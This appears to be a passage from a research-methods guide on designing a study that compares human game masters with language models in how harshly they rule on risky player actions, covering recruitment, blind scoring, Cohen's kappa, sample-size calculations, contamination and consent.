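A mismatch that looks small can spoil a comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how AI companies report tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human expert scores, so the three researchers added some from other publications. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of just one. Reed and colleagues disclosed this,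 but a reader who missed the note would have underrated the experts.

Equal conditions needn't be identical. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Superficial constraints can also affect performance. He suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, and adapting the task to each. A single test needn't use all three.

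In one of his examples, programs labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These mistakes look absurd, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. Humans and models ruling on Mara's jump should therefore answer in the same format.

A game master should also be able to see the rules summary and the character's abilities throughout, so that the comparison doesn't test memory. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, showed people blurred reminders of earlier pictures for the same reason when comparing them with an algorithm at recognising unfamiliar objects. People also get tired, so each person should see the transcripts in a different random order and be able to take a break.

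*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies Firestone's distinction to language models in general. The distinction is of limited use for measuring softening, because players experience a model's performance. If a model has Mara land safely, it doesn't help her player that the model could have described the danger correctly. But the distinction can help a developer find the cause of softening. If a model estimates that 30% of such jumps end in death or maiming but imposes those outcomes in only 5% of its rulings, teaching it more about falls probably wouldn't fix the softening.

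### Choosing the game masters

Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as participants, since they have their own ideas about how to do the task. *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of automated game balancing, had people play against language models, and all of those people were co-authors of the paper. That may do little harm when a study measures who wins a game, but it would be a serious problem here, because a researcher who suspects that models soften consequences may have Mara die to support that view.

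One workable plan is to recruit 32 game masters, eight in each of four groups. Half would have run games for one to three years and half for more than ten. Within each half, eight would usually let the dice stand and eight would often bend a result for the sake of the story. Asking what someone did the last time a fluke roll threatened a character is better than asking for a label, since "old-school" means different things to different people. Everyone should have run at least ten sessions in the past year, as a rough test of competence.

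Game masters recruited from one forum would probably have similar habits, so the study should recruit from clubs, shops and play-by-post sites. The advertisement shouldn't mention AI softening consequences, because that might attract people who pride themselves on being harsh.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting AI tests that covers much of this. Researchers following it report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what motivated them, how much time they had and used, and what resources they could consult. They also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. The checklist is for chemical and biological tests and covers only reporting, so a badly designed study could satisfy it by describing its flaws fully.

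Its example of good practice pays experts a bonus for high scores, but a flat hourly rate is safer here. These rulings have no correct answer, so game masters offered a bonus would try to guess what the researchers wanted.

The spread of the human rulings matters as much as their average. These two invented groups of game masters both impose severe outcomes 30% of the time on average:

| Model's rate | Every game master is at 30% | Half are at 5%, half at 55% |
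|---|---|---|
| 10% | Softer than all of them | Harsher than half of them |
| 30% | Matches all of them | Matches none of them |

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found a lot of disagreement among people even on tests that supposedly had one right answer. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. The paper recommends comparing a model with the whole distribution of human answers, using similar numbers of answers from the model and from people.

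They also distinguish people who disagree about a case from people who have understood the question differently. If half of the game masters picture a six-foot gap between the roofs and the rest picture twenty feet, the spread in their answers is weak evidence of differences in style. A pilot with four or five people who won't take part in the main study should catch most of these ambiguities.

### Scoring without knowing who wrote what

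People scoring severity shouldn't know whether a human or a model wrote a ruling. Researchers can shuffle the rulings and remove names and unusual formatting. Scorers may still recognise a model's style, so they should also guess the source of each ruling. If they guess much better than chance, the researchers should check whether they gave lower scores to rulings they attributed to a model than to similar rulings they attributed to a human.

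Two people should score every ruling independently, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa. Suppose they sort 100 rulings into severe (level 3 or 4) and not severe:

| | Scorer B: severe | Scorer B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer A: severe** | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| **Scorer A: not severe** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, but some of that would happen by chance. If A called 25% severe and B called 23% severe at random, they would both say "severe" 5.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.23) and both say "not severe" 57.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.77). That makes 63.5% agreement by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

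**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.67**

This is decent, but better instructions could improve it. The correction for chance matters most when severe outcomes are rare. If both scorers called the same one ruling severe, each called six others severe that their partner didn't, and neither called the remaining 87 severe, they would again agree on 88 out of 100. Kappa would be only 0.08, because they agreed on just one of the 13 rulings that either scorer called severe.

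For the full 0–4 scale, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 4. Scorers should also mark rulings that block or replace the player's action.

Researchers should calculate kappa before the scorers discuss their scores and settle disagreements. When Reed and colleagues rated company reports, two of the three usually judged each item separately, then all three met to reach a consensus. They took a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. The same procedure would work here, as long as nobody reveals the sources until the scores are final.

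Using a language model as the scorer would be cheaper, but McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise text written by models in their own family and score it more favourably. People would have to check a sample of its scores against their own.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long generated texts, and found that the papers often left out the information needed to assess reliability.

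### How many rulings

Suppose human game masters impose severe outcomes after 30% of the risky choices and the model does so after 15%. A common goal is 80% power, meaning that a study would detect such a difference four times in five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent rulings needed on each side is

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118**

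The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Twelve rulings by one person aren't independent, though, because someone who kills Mara will probably be harsh to other heroes too. If the correlation between two rulings by the same person is ρ and each person makes *m* rulings, the required number grows by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2**

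So the study needs 118 × 3.2, or about 378 human rulings, which means 32 game masters. Here is how the requirement changes with the number of rulings per person, keeping the correlation at 0.2:

| Rulings per game master | Design effect | Human rulings needed | Game masters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 118 | 118 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 189 | 48 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 378 | 32 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 661 | 28 |

Doubling each person's work from 12 to 24 rulings saves only four people. No amount of extra work would bring the number below 24.

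*RuleSmith* omits this adjustment and treats its games as independent. Its human players won 55 of 60 games against the smaller of two models, but only three people played those games, twenty each. If the correlation between games by the same player was 0.2, the design effect was 4.8 and the 60 games were equivalent to about 12 or 13 independent ones.

The 0.2 correlation is an assumption, and the number of game masters needed depends heavily on it. At 0.4, the study would need 54. With an average rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.2 means that game masters' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Their observed rates would have a slightly larger standard deviation, about 24 points, because each is based on only twelve rulings.

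The model's runs don't need the same adjustment if each run starts afresh and the aim is to describe only that model. With 32 game masters, 118 model runs would give the planned 80% power. Running the model once for every human ruling (384 times) raises the power to about 91%, with a 95% margin of error of around 9 points on the estimated gap. That is enough to distinguish a 15-point gap from zero, but not from a 10-point gap.

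Collecting and scoring the transcripts would be cheap by research standards. At $20 an hour, paying 32 game masters for two hours each costs $1,280. Two scorers who spend a minute on each ruling, including the routine ones, need about 30 hours between them, which adds $600. Recruiting 40 game masters to allow for dropouts would cost a little more.

More game masters wouldn't fix a narrow choice of scenarios. If nine of the twelve scenarios involve heights, the study mostly measures how game masters rule on falls. Researchers could write 48 scenarios and give each person a different twelve, so that every scenario gets eight human rulings. Eight rulings are too few to give a reliable rate for any single scenario, but the overall gap between the game masters and the model would apply to a wider range of play.

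Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main measure, their sample size and their rules for excluding people. Otherwise they could try level 3, level 4 and the average severity, then report whichever makes the model look softest.

### Watched game masters and borrowed prose

Game masters may rule differently when they know researchers will read their rulings. Some would probably follow the rules more carefully than they do at home, and others might kill a hero to avoid looking weak. Researchers can check for this by asking participants who run play-by-post games for rulings they wrote before they heard of the study. If someone spared nearly every hero in those games but kills a third of them in the experiment, the experiment has probably changed their behaviour. The players in the old games would also have to agree, and those games won't have presented the same choices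 as the experiment, so only a large difference would be convincing.

Participants may also have a chatbot write their rulings. Suppose the true rates are 30% for humans and 10% for the model under test, and one in five "human" rulings comes from that model. The apparent human rate falls to 26%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the rulings come from a model harsher than the human participants, the gap could grow instead.

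The instructions should forbid AI help, as the human test in McCaslin and colleagues' example does. Hourly pay reduces the temptation to use it, since finishing quickly earns nothing extra. The form can also block pasting and, with permission, record how the text was typed. Someone could still retype a chatbot's answer, so a few supervised sessions would be worth running for comparison.

Excluding rulings because they sound like a chatbot would be a bad idea. If researchers associate chatbots with mercy, they may exclude the most lenient human game masters and make human game masters as a group look harsher than they are.

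### Adventures the model already knows

A famous published adventure is a poor source of scenarios because its text, and players' accounts of how their characters died in it, may be in the model's training data. Ying and colleagues raise the same concern about well-known psychological tests. The model might reproduce the printed outcome from memory instead of making its own ruling. Experienced game masters may remember the adventure too.

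Changing the names helps a little, but a distinctive trap is still recognisable. It's safer to write new scenarios and keep them offline until the study is over. Sending them to a company's model could still put them in later training data, so researchers should use a service that promises not to train on submissions, or run a downloadable model themselves. Keeping half of the scenarios unpublished would allow a fair test of the next model.

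### Consent and copyright

Cowley and colleagues recommend telling participants that they are in a research study, giving them someone to contact and letting them withdraw without penalty. They also recommend fair pay, review by an ethics board where required, and warnings about violent material. *RuleSmith* went without ethics review, partly because its authors were their own participants. That reason doesn't apply to a study that recruits strangers to write about maiming and death.

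Researchers can withhold their hypothesis until the end of the study if the ethics board agrees, but they should tell game masters how their text will be used. The consent form should ask separately about letting two scorers read the rulings, publishing them, and using them to train a model, because some game masters who accept the first two won't want a company to train on their writing. The form should also give a deadline for withdrawal, because researchers can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

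Free play makes consent harder. Everyone in the session has to agree, and if one player withdraws, removing their lines may make the rest incomprehensible. Players also mention their jobs, families and health between turns. Frozen transcripts written for the study avoid these problems because they contain no real player's words.

A game master probably owns the copyright in an original ruling, so researchers need a licence to publish it. A recorded session may also include passages from a commercial adventure, which the game master can't license. New scenarios and a rule set with an open licence avoid most of these problems. The law differs between countries, so a university's legal office should check the consent form before the first game master signs it.
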